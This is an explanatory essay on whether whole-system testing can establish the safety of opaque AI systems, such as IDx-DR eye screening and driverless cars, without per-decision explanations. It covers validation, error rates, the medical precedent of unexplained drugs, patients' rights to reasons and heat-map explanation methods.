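# Establishing the safety of AI systems by testing the whole system, without explaining each decision

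## What testing a system means, and what explaining a decision means

System-level testing of an AI system means measuring the results of the whole system, including its users, their procedures and the fallbacks for when it fails, in conditions like those of use. It matters most for systems whose individual outputs nobody can reliably explain. Many such systems come from machine learning, in which software sets its internal values from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some are used where an error can blind or kill someone. Doctors have long prescribed drugs that nobody can fully explain either, because trials showed that the drugs help. Philosophers, clinicians and engineers disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to software.

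A primary care clinic might screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can end in blindness. A member of staff photographs the patient's eyes and uploads the pictures to software such as IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018. IDx-DR returns either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to screen again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). No doctor has to look at the photographs. A patient with a referral may well ask what the software found in them, and the clinic has no reliable answer. The clinic still has to decide whether to act on the referral, and whether to trust an all-clear when a patient whose disease is missed could lose their sight.

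Or suppose that a driverless car brakes hard on a street that looks empty. Its engineers have the sensor recordings and every number in the neural network (a large web of simple calculations, with connection strengths set by training) that produced the braking command. They may still not know whether the car braked for a shadow, a reflection or a real hazard, so they cannot tell from this one event whether it will brake when a child steps out. But they can count how often the car brakes needlessly, and how often it fails to brake when it should, over a known number of miles. The question is whether such counts can be enough to establish that the car is safe.

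### Opacity

An opaque system is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even with full access to its code. That last condition excludes much of what people call opacity. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, a reader's lack of technical training, and the way machine-learning algorithms work at scale. Disclosure removes the first kind and training removes the second, but neither removes the third, which *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of AI in medicine, discusses as "cognitive mismatch", because the calculation runs in far too many dimensions for human reasoning to track. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) contrasts this with an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a proprietary program that courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Its documentation suggests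 that it is not too complex to understand. A court could order the program disclosed, but such an order would not make a deep neural network understandable.

Developers have the same trouble as everyone else explaining a system's individual decisions, and Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, attributes this to how they build it. They choose the type of network, the learning algorithm and the training data, and the algorithm then sets the weights. Because the weights interact in nonlinear ways, someone who knows every weight still has almost no understanding of how a particular input led to a particular output. Zednik starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, which treats a system as opaque relative to a particular person at a particular time. Opacity in this sense depends on what people currently know about the system, so it can shrink as tools improve.

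*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a system is allowed to rewrite its own program during operation and nobody can tell afterwards with certainty which code ran. Test results for such a system apply to a version that may no longer exist. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) locked the complete IDx-DR system before the trial they report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, so their results apply to one fixed version.

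### Three things called an explanation

A per-decision explanation is an account, usually produced afterwards, of why the system gave a particular output for a particular input. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, gives the example of a heat map, a copy of a medical image in which red marks the areas of high importance for the output and blue the areas of lower importance. For other kinds of input, the explanation can be a list of weighted features. One way to make such a list is to feed the system many slightly altered copies of the input, record the output for each, fit a simple formula to the results and read off its weights. A language model can also write out its reasoning in sentences. All these kinds of explanation can misdescribe the system's calculation, and Holm reports critics who object that they need not give the actual reasons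 behind an output.

A readable model doesn't need its decisions explained afterwards. If a clinic referred every patient whose photographs showed more than a set number of haemorrhages, anyone could check the rule by hand. Zednik distinguishes building readable models, which avoids the black box problem, from analysing an opaque model afterwards, which tries to solve it. Products can fall in between. IDx-DR has separate detectors for the typical signs of retinopathy, including microaneurysms (small bulges in the vessels), haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits), and another algorithm combines their outputs into one result. In principle, a developer can see which detector responded. But most of the detectors are themselves neural networks, so it is still just as hard to explain why one of them classified a bright patch as an exudate.

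People also use "explaining a system" to mean describing in general how it works and where it fails. Abràmoff and colleagues found that IDx-DR raised fewer false alarms in patients over 65, and suggested that this was because younger people more often have a highly reflective membrane on the retina, which can look like exudates. A clinic can therefore expect more false alarms among younger patients, although it still cannot tell whether a particular referral is a false alarm.

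The dispute about testing concerns only per-decision explanations. Someone who thinks tests can establish safety without them may still prefer a readable model where it performs as well as an opaque one, and needs general knowledge of how systems fail to design good tests. The information needed depends largely on who is asking. Zednik distinguishes, among others, the people a system makes decisions about from the examiners who check it for safety. A patient wants to know why the system reached a particular decision about them, but even from a perfect answer to that question, a regulator would learn very little about how often the system is wrong, and for whom.

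### Verification, validation and the whole system

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, while validation checks that it does what people need where they actually use it. Suppose a driverless car's specification requires full braking within a fifth of a second after the software registers a pedestrian. Engineers can verify that on a test track. A car whose software does not register people in wheelchairs can still meet this requirement, but it fails validation.

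The FDA asked for both software tests and clinical tests of IDx-DR, according to the agency's summary, which the firm Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*. The maker described its tests of single software units, of units working together and of the complete system, with pass/fail criteria. It also had to supply clinical tests under the expected conditions of use, and evidence on how its training programme affected the people who would take the photographs. The special controls, which are the conditions the FDA attached to this type of device, do not require the software to give a reason for each result.

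Verification of conventional software can go as far as a mathematical proof that a certain fault cannot occur. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that neural networks cannot be verified this way, because testing can reveal their defects but never prove that they have none. He also objects to judging AI by behaviour alone. A driving examiner can assume that a human candidate understands the traffic rules and has some idea of what other drivers intend, but cannot assume either of an AI that passes the same test. This is a good reason not to test AI with short exams designed for people. It is a weaker objection to testing whole systems for safety, because Sifakis classes safety as a behavioural property, which observers can define from inputs and outputs without looking inside the system. His doubt about safety testing is whether anybody can test enough.

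### Stored images, clinics and patients

The cheapest way to test an eye-screening system is to run its model on stored photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a test of this kind, which compared Google's software with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images were gradable, so the test could measure how well the model reads usable photographs, but not how often clinics will manage to take them.

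In use, a nurse has to take the photograph first. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics and found that conditions there affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. In the IDx-DR trial, where clinic staff took the pictures after four hours of training, the system found 87 percent of the patients with disease. An almost identical system had found 97 percent on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the stricter standard used in the trial. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same flat photographs that the software received, but in the trial they graded wider, stereoscopic ones taken by professional photographers, so they could find disease that lay outside the software's pictures.

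Accuracy figures usually leave out patients who get no result. In the trial, the software returned a result for 96 percent of the participants whom the experts had graded. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* describes a group of 1,716 patients in which IDx-DR could not analyse the images of 25.5 percent.

The system also includes the people who check the software's work. In a later Thai study of more than 7,600 patients, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, retina specialists read every image again as a safety mechanism. The study's accuracy figures are for the software alone, but its patients' safety depended on the specialists too, so a clinic that drops the specialists is running a different system. Testing can also continue after launch. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*,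 checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from a deployment that had reached more than 600,000.

Whether screening helps patients is a separate question. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye exam during a clinic visit or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, all 81 in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 in the other group. The software flagged 25 of the 81, and 16 of those saw a specialist within the six months. The other nine had not yet received any care as a result of the exam. Even a completed specialist visit does not show that the patient's sight was saved.

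Researchers evaluate medical imaging with a six-level hierarchy that Fryback and Thornbury proposed in 1991. From lowest to highest, the levels are technical performance, diagnostic accuracy, effects on the doctor's thinking, effects on treatment, patient outcomes, and effects on society. *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of 173 commercial products, sorts the published evidence by these levels. *Beyond Accuracy*, which applies the hierarchy to tests for infectious diseases, notes that studies for FDA clearance commonly address the lowest two levels. It also repeats Fryback and Thornbury's warning that each level is necessary but none is sufficient alone. Driverless cars can be evaluated at similar levels, from the model's performance on recorded sensor data, to the car's performance on a real road with its fallbacks, to the injuries that result over many miles.

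### The measures

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. In the IDx-DR trial, 198 of the participants with usable results had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. In this trial it was 556 of 621, or 89.5 percent. Neither figure means much alone. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports a system that hardly ever raised a false alarm for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, but missed nearly three cases in four. Its specificity was 99.7 percent and its sensitivity was 26.5 percent.

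The failure rate is the number of harmful failures per unit of use, such as a mile, a flight hour or a patient. It depends on both the software and how common the danger is. If 100 of every 1,000 patients screened have a disease and the software misses 12.6 percent of them, it misses about 13 patients per 1,000 screened. If only 20 in 1,000 have the disease, the same software misses two or three.

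All these figures come from samples, so researchers report an interval with a confidence level, which is the share of intervals that would contain the true value if they repeated the study many times. For the 81 exams completed out of 81, the observed rate is 100 percent, but the 95 percent interval that Wolf and colleagues give starts at 95.5 percent. The result is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to 4.5 percent. If the true completion rate were $p$, the chance of 81 completions out of 81 would be $p^{81}$. At $p = 0.955$ that chance is about 2.5 percent, the most that a two-sided 95 percent interval leaves out at either end.

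Operating conditions are the stated places, populations, equipment and circumstances for which a system has approval. The FDA (2018) authorised IDx-DR for people aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, using photographs from one camera, the Topcon NW400. Wolf and colleagues enrolled people aged 8 to 21 and acknowledge that the device was not cleared for that age group. For a driverless car, the conditions might name a city, a top speed and the kinds of weather in which it may drive.

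### What "safe enough" can mean

No test shows that a system carries no risk, and regulators do not ask for that. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, defines risk as a combination of the severity and probability of a mishap. It requires only that a system introduce no "unacceptable" risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are unacceptable.

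One way is to fix a failure rate in advance. For critical tasks, Sifakis names a rate on the order of $10^{-8}$ per hour of operation, or one failure in 100 million hours, more than 11,000 years of continuous running. He considers this impossible at present with AI components. The trial of IDx-DR set less strict thresholds in advance, 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. According to the FDA's summary, these reflected regulatory requirements and the number of participants the maker expected to enrol. Even a threshold fixed in advance can therefore depend partly on how large a trial the maker can afford.

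Another way is to require that the system do no worse than a human benchmark, the failure rate of people doing the same task in comparable conditions. This benchmark can be hard to set. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies of ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly, with sensitivities of 33, 34 and 73 percent against the same grading standard. Software that found half of all cases would do better than the doctors in two of these studies and worse than those in the third. Anyone setting a benchmark for self-driving cars must also decide whether to include drunk drivers.

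British safety law instead requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. An operator must add a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. By this standard, a driverless car could crash less often than human drivers and still not be safe enough, if a cheap extra sensor would prevent many of the remaining crashes. Counting crashes is therefore not enough to show that the car meets the standard, because someone also has to find out which crashes the sensor would have prevented.

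## The argument that validation is enough

When screening software sends a clinic a referral without a reason, the clinic has to decide whether it may act on it. Holm compares two answers. On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output only if someone gives her an after-the-fact explanation that lets her understand why the system produced it. On the Validation View, she is justified in using it if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices.

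Under the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using a system's output only if she has an explanation for it, while under the Validation View it is enough that the system has passed validation. The first condition is necessary and the second sufficient, so the views are not exact opposites. Anyone who holds both must accept that every validated system comes with explanations. IDx-DR is a counterexample, so at least one of the views is false. Holm comes close to rejecting both. He argues that validation falls short for decisions that doctors and patients should make together, but he allows that in other cases a system's proven accuracy may justify a clinician in using its output without any explanation.

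Both views are about whether to use an output, which is a broader question than whether the system is safe. The Validation View claims both that tests can establish that a system is safe enough and that a clinician needs nothing more before relying on it. An objection may refute the second claim without refuting the first.

The case for the first claim draws on several authors, and in premises it runs as follows:

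1. Whether a system is safe depends on its outcomes under its operating conditions.
2. People can measure those outcomes without knowing how the system produces them.
3. Medicine already accepts well-tested treatments whose mechanism nobody knows.
4. Per-decision explanations add little evidence of safety to what tests provide.

Therefore, tests of the whole system can establish that an opaque system is safe, without per-decision explanations.

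If safety is a matter of outcomes, and people can measure outcomes without knowing the mechanism, those two premises alone imply that validation is enough. The rest of the argument addresses two objections. The medical precedent is a response to people who think this standard of evidence is too low for matters of life and death, and the claim about explanations is a response to people who accept the tests but think explanations would make the evidence much stronger.

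### Safety as a matter of outcomes

In *Beyond Explainability*, the legal scholars Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) want regulators to put validation at the centre of AI law because it deals with outcomes rather than processes. They sort systems by whether people can interpret them and whether their outputs are reliable. A neural network that has passed rigorous tests is "valid-opaque". An interpretable system that nobody has tested enough is "pre-valid", and they consider it unsuitable for high-stakes use, however clear its reasoning. Suppose a clinic refers only patients with more than ten haemorrhages in the eye. Anyone can understand that rule, but it is dangerous if many of the patients who go blind have fewer than ten.

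*"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) cites with approval the opposing view that a medical application is safe only if people can inspect it and see how it might fail. This view seems to confuse being safe with finding out whether something is safe. A car whose sensors fail in fog is unsafe in fog even if nobody has ever inspected the sensors. Inspection matters because it can reveal the weakness before the car meets fog, so it is a source of evidence about outcomes. The objection does make explicit what the premise only implies, that the outcomes that matter include those that would occur in circumstances nobody has met yet. A record of past outcomes is only evidence about them. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel therefore claim too much when they write that validation "inherently ensures safety", and they themselves ask for research into how far anyone can assess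 validity in systems that change.

A more practical objection is that developers measure the wrong outcome. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) argues that better diagnostic accuracy does not guarantee healthier patients, because doctors have to accept a diagnosis and act on it. The paper reports interviews in which some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine, and did not need it to be very accurate. Doctors may also ignore an accurate system they cannot understand. For example, an opaque system that detects 95 percent of cancers, but whose warnings doctors follow only 70 percent of the time, would lead to treatment for about 67 of every 100 patients with cancer. An interpretable system that detects 88 percent, and whose warnings doctors follow 90 percent of the time, would lead to treatment for about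 79.

These numbers are invented, but the possibility is real. It is a strong argument against choosing a system by its accuracy on stored images, but not against testing the whole system, because only a test that includes the doctors could show which product does better. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) call for this kind of test in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They want regulators to focus on how a device performs "in the hands of its intended users" and to require well-designed clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices.

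### Reliability as a reason

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that people can know a system is trustworthy without being able to follow its workings. They base this on a theory called computational reliabilism, which descends from process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, few people can explain how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing that there is a chair in front of them when they see one. *Grounds for trust* (2019) adapts this theory to computer simulations and gives four sources of reliability that don't require anyone to trace the calculation: verification and validation; tests of whether the results survive changes to the assumptions; the record of earlier successes and failures; and expert knowledge.

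In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) calls the theory "externalist", which means that a belief may be justified by something the believer cannot inspect. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. If a man's hunches about tomorrow's weather are nearly always right, a strict reliabilist has to say that he is justified in believing them, even if he has never checked them. A critic will reply that the man has no more reason to trust his hunches than anyone else has to trust theirs, and that reliability becomes a reason only when somebody has evidence of it.

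The critic may well be right about the man, but a clinic with trial results can read them, question how the investigators chose the patients, and compare the figures with those of other systems. This can give it ordinary reasons to trust the system, which a reader can accept without accepting reliabilism. Individual doctors do not need to check these reasons themselves. Babic and colleagues point out that many physicians know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and rely on knowing that the FDA approved the drugs and that other experts scrutinise them. They suggest treating medical AI the same way, with people using it because they trust someone else's assessment. The quality of that assessment is then crucial, because doctors who rely on it will usually not notice if it was poor.

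In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find an inconsistency in Durán and Jongsma's article. Most of the article treats reliability as enough reason to trust a system's results, but one passage describes transparency as "necessary, although not sufficient" for that trust. Only the first position supports the argument for testing.

Véliz and colleagues also object that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine an algorithm that judges how severe a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and in doubtful cases the algorithm correctly gives people from that postcode a more serious diagnosis. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk is gone, but the algorithm still gives the more serious diagnosis, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Such overtreatment is hard to notice,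 because a patient who does well after an unnecessary operation looks like a success. They conclude that only randomised trials would reveal it. This is an objection to relying on old tests, and their proposed remedy is to test again. Somebody might have run the new test sooner if an explanation had listed the postcode among the important factors.

### From the average to one patient

A trial gives a failure rate for a group, whereas a doctor has one patient in front of her. In the IDx-DR trial, the software referred 238 of the participants with usable results, and 173 of them had the disease, so a referral was right about 73 percent of the time. It would be a mistake to tell a patient elsewhere that her referral has a 73 percent chance of being right. That chance depends on how common the disease is where she lives. If $\pi$ is the share of screened people who have the disease, then

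$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{referral}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

In the trial, $\pi$ was about 24 percent. Suppose the same software is used in a clinic where 5 percent of people have the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. By the formula, only about 30 percent of the people it refers would have the disease, so most referrals would be false alarms.

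The clinic can correct for this if it knows its own patients. A deeper difficulty, the reference-class problem, is that every patient belongs to many groups at once. She may be over 65, have had diabetes for thirty years and have small pupils, and the software may have a different failure rate in each of these groups. A narrower group matches her better but has fewer members in the trial. If the software failed on one in fifty patients like her, a trial with twenty of them would record no failures about two times in three.

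Judging people by the wrong group can be unjust. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo gives an English example in comments on her essay *The AI/ML Wars* (Mayo, 2022). When the pandemic prevented school-leaving exams, officials used an algorithm that took account of each school's past results. It tended to raise the marks of pupils at private schools and lower those of pupils from poorer areas. A strong pupil at a weak school could therefore lose marks because of how earlier pupils had done. Averages can also mislead when two groups differ. Mayo considers a machine that succeeds in 90 percent of operations and a doctor who succeeds in 80 percent, and notes that the doctor may get the most difficult patients. If the doctor treats equal numbers of ordinary and difficult patients, and succeeds with 95 percent of the ordinary ones and 65 percent of the difficult ones, her average is 80 percent,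 but an ordinary patient would still be safer with her than with the machine.

An explanation can sometimes narrow the group, though it does not remove this problem. Suppose the heat map for one referral highlights a smudge at the edge of the photograph. The doctor now has reason to compare this output with others that depended on smudges, rather than with the overall average. This is probably the best argument for using per-decision explanations as evidence of safety. But how much the heat map should worry her still depends on how often referrals with such maps turn out to be wrong, and someone has to count the errors to find out.

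A regulator who looks only at an overall error rate can overlook a dangerous rate in one group. If software misses 10 percent of cases in a group that makes up nine tenths of the people with the disease, and 40 percent in the remaining tenth, its overall miss rate is 13 percent, which looks tolerable. Supporters of validation know this. Holm, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, whose 2021 article is the main medical statement of the Validation View, ask for rigorous tests on as many distinct populations as possible, and for proof that a system does not disproportionately harm marginalised groups. The premise about measurement still holds in this form, but it requires more of testers, who must report results for each group that might differ and state when a group was too small to support a conclusion.

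### The precedent in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain why it works. London concluded that when the causes are not fully understood, careful tests of a treatment's practical benefits matter more than an explanation of its mechanism. Ghassemi and colleagues, whom Mayo quotes, give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors consider safe and effective because of many randomised trials, although there are competing explanations of how it works.

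He went further, arguing that any preference for a less accurate system carries a risk to patients, so a blanket preference for simple models is "simply a lethal prejudice" without proof of some compensating benefit. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that a preference for accurate black boxes could itself be lethal if doctors use readable systems better. They accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems altogether. It shows that opacity alone need not disqualify something from medical use, but leaves open whether a readable system would be preferable where one exists.

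London's stronger claim also depends on a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which may not exist in a given case. Rueda and colleagues note that some recent medical systems are both accurate and explainable. Cynthia Rudin has proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A supporter of testing can accept that rule, because applying it requires testing whether the two models perform equally well.

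Véliz and colleagues identify two differences between aspirin and algorithms. The first is that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. Developers can meet this objection by locking the software, as the developers of IDx-DR did before its trial. The second difference is that aspirin's mechanism is a fact of nature, while an algorithm's depends on the people who build it. A company that builds an opaque system might have built a readable one, and a regulator can reasonably ask why it did not. But the answer does not change the system's failure rate. The comparison with aspirin also leaves out details of trial design, which affect how far drug trials can serve as a model for software.

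### What an explanation adds

Babic and colleagues doubt that explanations would improve on the evidence from tests, because developers fit the simple formula behind a typical explanation to the black box's predictions, not to the original data, and the black box still makes the decisions. The formula cannot match the predictions perfectly, or the black box would be unnecessary. Changing a few pixels in an image may also produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing the system better.

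Durán and Jongsma make a more general argument about using a program $P$ to explain a black box $A$. A doctor who looks at a heat map from $P$ may conclude that she can see how $A$ reached its result, but she needs a reason to believe that $P$ represents $A$ correctly. If $P$ is too complicated for her to follow, she has only moved the problem from $A$ to $P$, and she would need the same kind of reason to trust a third program that explained $P$.

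If good test results can justify trust in $A$ without anyone following its calculations, they can also justify trust in $P$. Researchers could check whether $P$ correctly predicts how $A$'s output will change when they alter the input. The argument therefore shows only that explanations need testing too, not that they are worthless. Mayo quotes Ghassemi and colleagues, who complain that researchers rarely test explanations. Mayo also quotes a similar complaint from David Watson, who works on explanation methods himself, that the methods come without estimates of their expected error rates.

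Holm defends imperfect explanations by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which describes gas molecules in a simplified, strictly false way but still helps people understand how gases behave. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) adds that people rely every day on explanations from human experts that do not match how the experts actually reached their judgements. It cites experiments in which explanations helped users predict a system's outputs or notice its mistakes, and others in which they made users' performance worse. If explanations make a clinic safer, tests that compare its results with and without them will show it. An explanation can then be tested as one more component of the system, like a better camera or a longer training course for nurses.

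Knowledge of how a model works in general is arguably better evidence of safety than explanations of individual decisions. One model, trained on hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia, ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. The predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual treatment, but a hospital that used them to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in serious danger. A test on stored records would not have revealed the danger, and a trial of the actual decision would have revealed it only after some patients had come to harm. Developers found the fault without a trial because they could read the model.

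The case shows that testers should use whatever they can learn about a model before they try it on patients. It does not support demands for a reason with each output, because the fault was a general pattern that developers could find by studying the model and its data. Theories about how something works are still a poor substitute for a trial. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. This was plausible, but trials eventually showed that it was wrong.

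### Patients' claims to reasons

Even if tests establish that a system is safe, some people may still be entitled to know why it made a decision about them. Durán and Jongsma accept a similar limit. They argue that reliability justifies a physician in believing a result but does not by itself justify her in acting on it. Véliz and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is justified in believing that a patient has cancer. That alone does not justify giving chemotherapy, because she also needs to consider what the patient wants.

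Holm builds his case against the Validation View on this point. Evidence-based medicine, as its proponents describe it, combines the best research with clinical skill and the patient's values. It therefore includes shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient discuss the options and the patient forms an informed preference. Holm takes an example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, who imagine an opaque system that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It recommends removing both breasts and lists the expected side effects. Her doctor knows that the system is very accurate but cannot tell her why it rates this operation as more likely to succeed than the alternatives. Holm concludes that the system's record does not justify deferring to it here.

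The example is persuasive, but it doesn't separate the different things the woman might want to know. She will want to know how her chances of survival differ between this operation and a smaller one, and good tests can provide that comparison, at least for women similar to her. She may also want to know what the system counts as a good result. Véliz and colleagues worry that a recommendation may contain hidden judgements about pain, length of life or bodily integrity. A system built to maximise years of life might rank the operations differently from one that also gave weight to keeping a breast. Developers can disclose the system's goal without tracing any single calculation. She needs an explanation of the individual decision only if she asks what about her own case made the difference.

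She may also reject the recommendation for reasons of her own. Holm imagines a patient called Hannah who would find one treatment very bad because it would prevent an activity that matters greatly to her. Even a highly accurate statistical output cannot settle what Hannah should do. A perfect explanation would not change that, so her case is an argument against letting any system decide alone. Babic and colleagues suggest letting people try different inputs and see how the results change. They mention a decision aid for parents whose child may be born at the limit of viability. The parents and a doctor can use it together to see how the uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation.

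The objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. Shared decision-making gives the woman with breast cancer a strong claim to the system's reasons. The claim is weak for a patient referred by an eye-screening system, because a specialist will examine her and can explain what he sees. It is also weak for a pedestrian, who makes no joint decision with an approaching self-driving car.

### Fairness when there is not enough for everyone

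A patient can also have a claim to reasons when a treatment goes to someone else instead of her. Babic and colleagues, who otherwise oppose requiring explanations, make an exception for a system that decides who may use a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use a readable model from the outset and accept some loss of accuracy to make the procedure fair.

Rueda and colleagues examine the same problem in liver transplants. For two decades, most countries have given priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting, using a score based on three blood measurements. Britain's newer Transplant Benefit System uses 28 variables, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient, to direct each liver to the patient in whom it should last longest. It is harder to follow, but each variable has a linear relationship with the result, so doctors can still assess how much each one contributed.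 Neural networks may predict more accurately who will survive a transplant, but they don't show doctors how much each variable contributed. Even if developers leave out a patient's occupation, ethnicity or address, the network may still infer the same information from a combination of medical variables.

A patient may die if such a network puts her too low on the list. Rueda and colleagues argue that she can demand to know the basis for the decision even if the network saves more lives overall than the older scores. Part of their concern is about outcomes. A network that systematically disadvantages one ethnic group does measurable harm, and tests by group can detect much of it. The rest of their concern is about procedure. Even if every group does equally well on average, a patient may have lost her place because of something that should not have counted.

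Rueda and colleagues do not rule out hospitals using opaque systems for this. They think accuracy may reasonably come first when there is enough for everyone, as when three livers are available for three or fewer compatible patients. The public may also be more willing to give up explanations than many ethicists are. Rueda and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred accuracy to interpretability when they had to choose between them in allocating scarce treatments. They also cite citizens' juries in which most members made the same choice for kidney transplants but valued explanations more in criminal justice. They acknowledge that these findings do not settle what anyone deserves.

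### Legal rights to an explanation

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the organisation based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right.

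The Act's right to an explanation is narrower than the phrase suggests. It covers the uses listed in the third annex, including hiring, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and the triage of emergency patients, but excludes one listed use, critical infrastructure. Medical devices and vehicles come under a different annex, so a patient does not gain the right merely because a result came from a high-risk medical device, nor does a pedestrian gain a right to the reasons for a car's braking. The Act covers accuracy and robustness separately, in Article 15.

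In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice ruled on an older right, under the EU's data protection regulation, to ask for meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company that made the assessment claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

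This right does not depend on how often the assessment was wrong. The customer would have had the same claim against a company whose scores were almost perfect. A company could also meet its duty to explain by giving every applicant a clear and truthful account of a scoring rule that was wrong half the time. A system can therefore meet either requirement, safety or the right to reasons, without meeting the other, so the objection from entitlement does not affect the four premises. It does defeat the Validation View's further claim that passing the tests is always enough to justify using a system.

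A hospital needs to ask both questions, because a maker who offers heat maps instead of a trial has not shown that its product is safe, and even excellent trial results do not by themselves justify rationing livers with a network that nobody can read. The hospital should decide whether patients have a strong claim to reasons before it buys a system, because meeting that claim may mean choosing a readable model and accepting more errors. Someone injured by a driverless car may also have a claim to learn why it did not stop, but the explanation protects other pedestrians only if engineers use it to change the car.

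## Whether explanations of single decisions help people catch errors

The main safety argument for explaining single decisions is that a person who sees the reason for an output can reject the output when the reason is bad. If a heat map shows that screening software referred a patient because of a smear on the lens, a nurse can clean the camera and take another photograph. For this to work, the explanation has to be faithful, meaning it identifies what caused the output. The nurse also has to use the explanation to reject bad outputs without rejecting good ones.

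For an explanation to help catch an error, someone must also read it before the system acts. Nobody can study a heat map in the moment before a driverless car brakes, and IDx-DR issues its referrals without a doctor looking at the photographs. The argument therefore applies mainly to systems that advise a person, such as software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor.

### How software computes an explanation

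A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers, $x$, that give the brightness of each pixel. A neural network turns this list into a score, $S(x)$, for a result such as "refer this patient". The simplest heat map uses the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the score changes when pixel $i$ alone becomes slightly brighter. Software works backwards through the network's layers to find this value for every pixel, then colours the pixels with the largest values red.

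The gradient can miss the very thing that decided the result. Imagine a score that rises with the darkness of a spot until the darkness reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If the spot has a darkness of 4, a slight change makes no difference to the score. The gradient is zero and the spot gets no colour, although without the spot the score would have been 0. A method called integrated gradients corrects this by starting from a baseline image $b$, often a black one, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real image. The value for pixel $i$ is

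$$E_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + t\,(x - b)\bigr)\, dt$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 along the first quarter of the path and 0 along the rest. The integral is therefore 1/4, so the spot receives $4 \times 1/4 = 1$, the whole score. Another common method, Grad-CAM, takes the gradient at a late layer of the network, where each value summarises a patch of the image, so its maps show blurred regions instead of single pixels.

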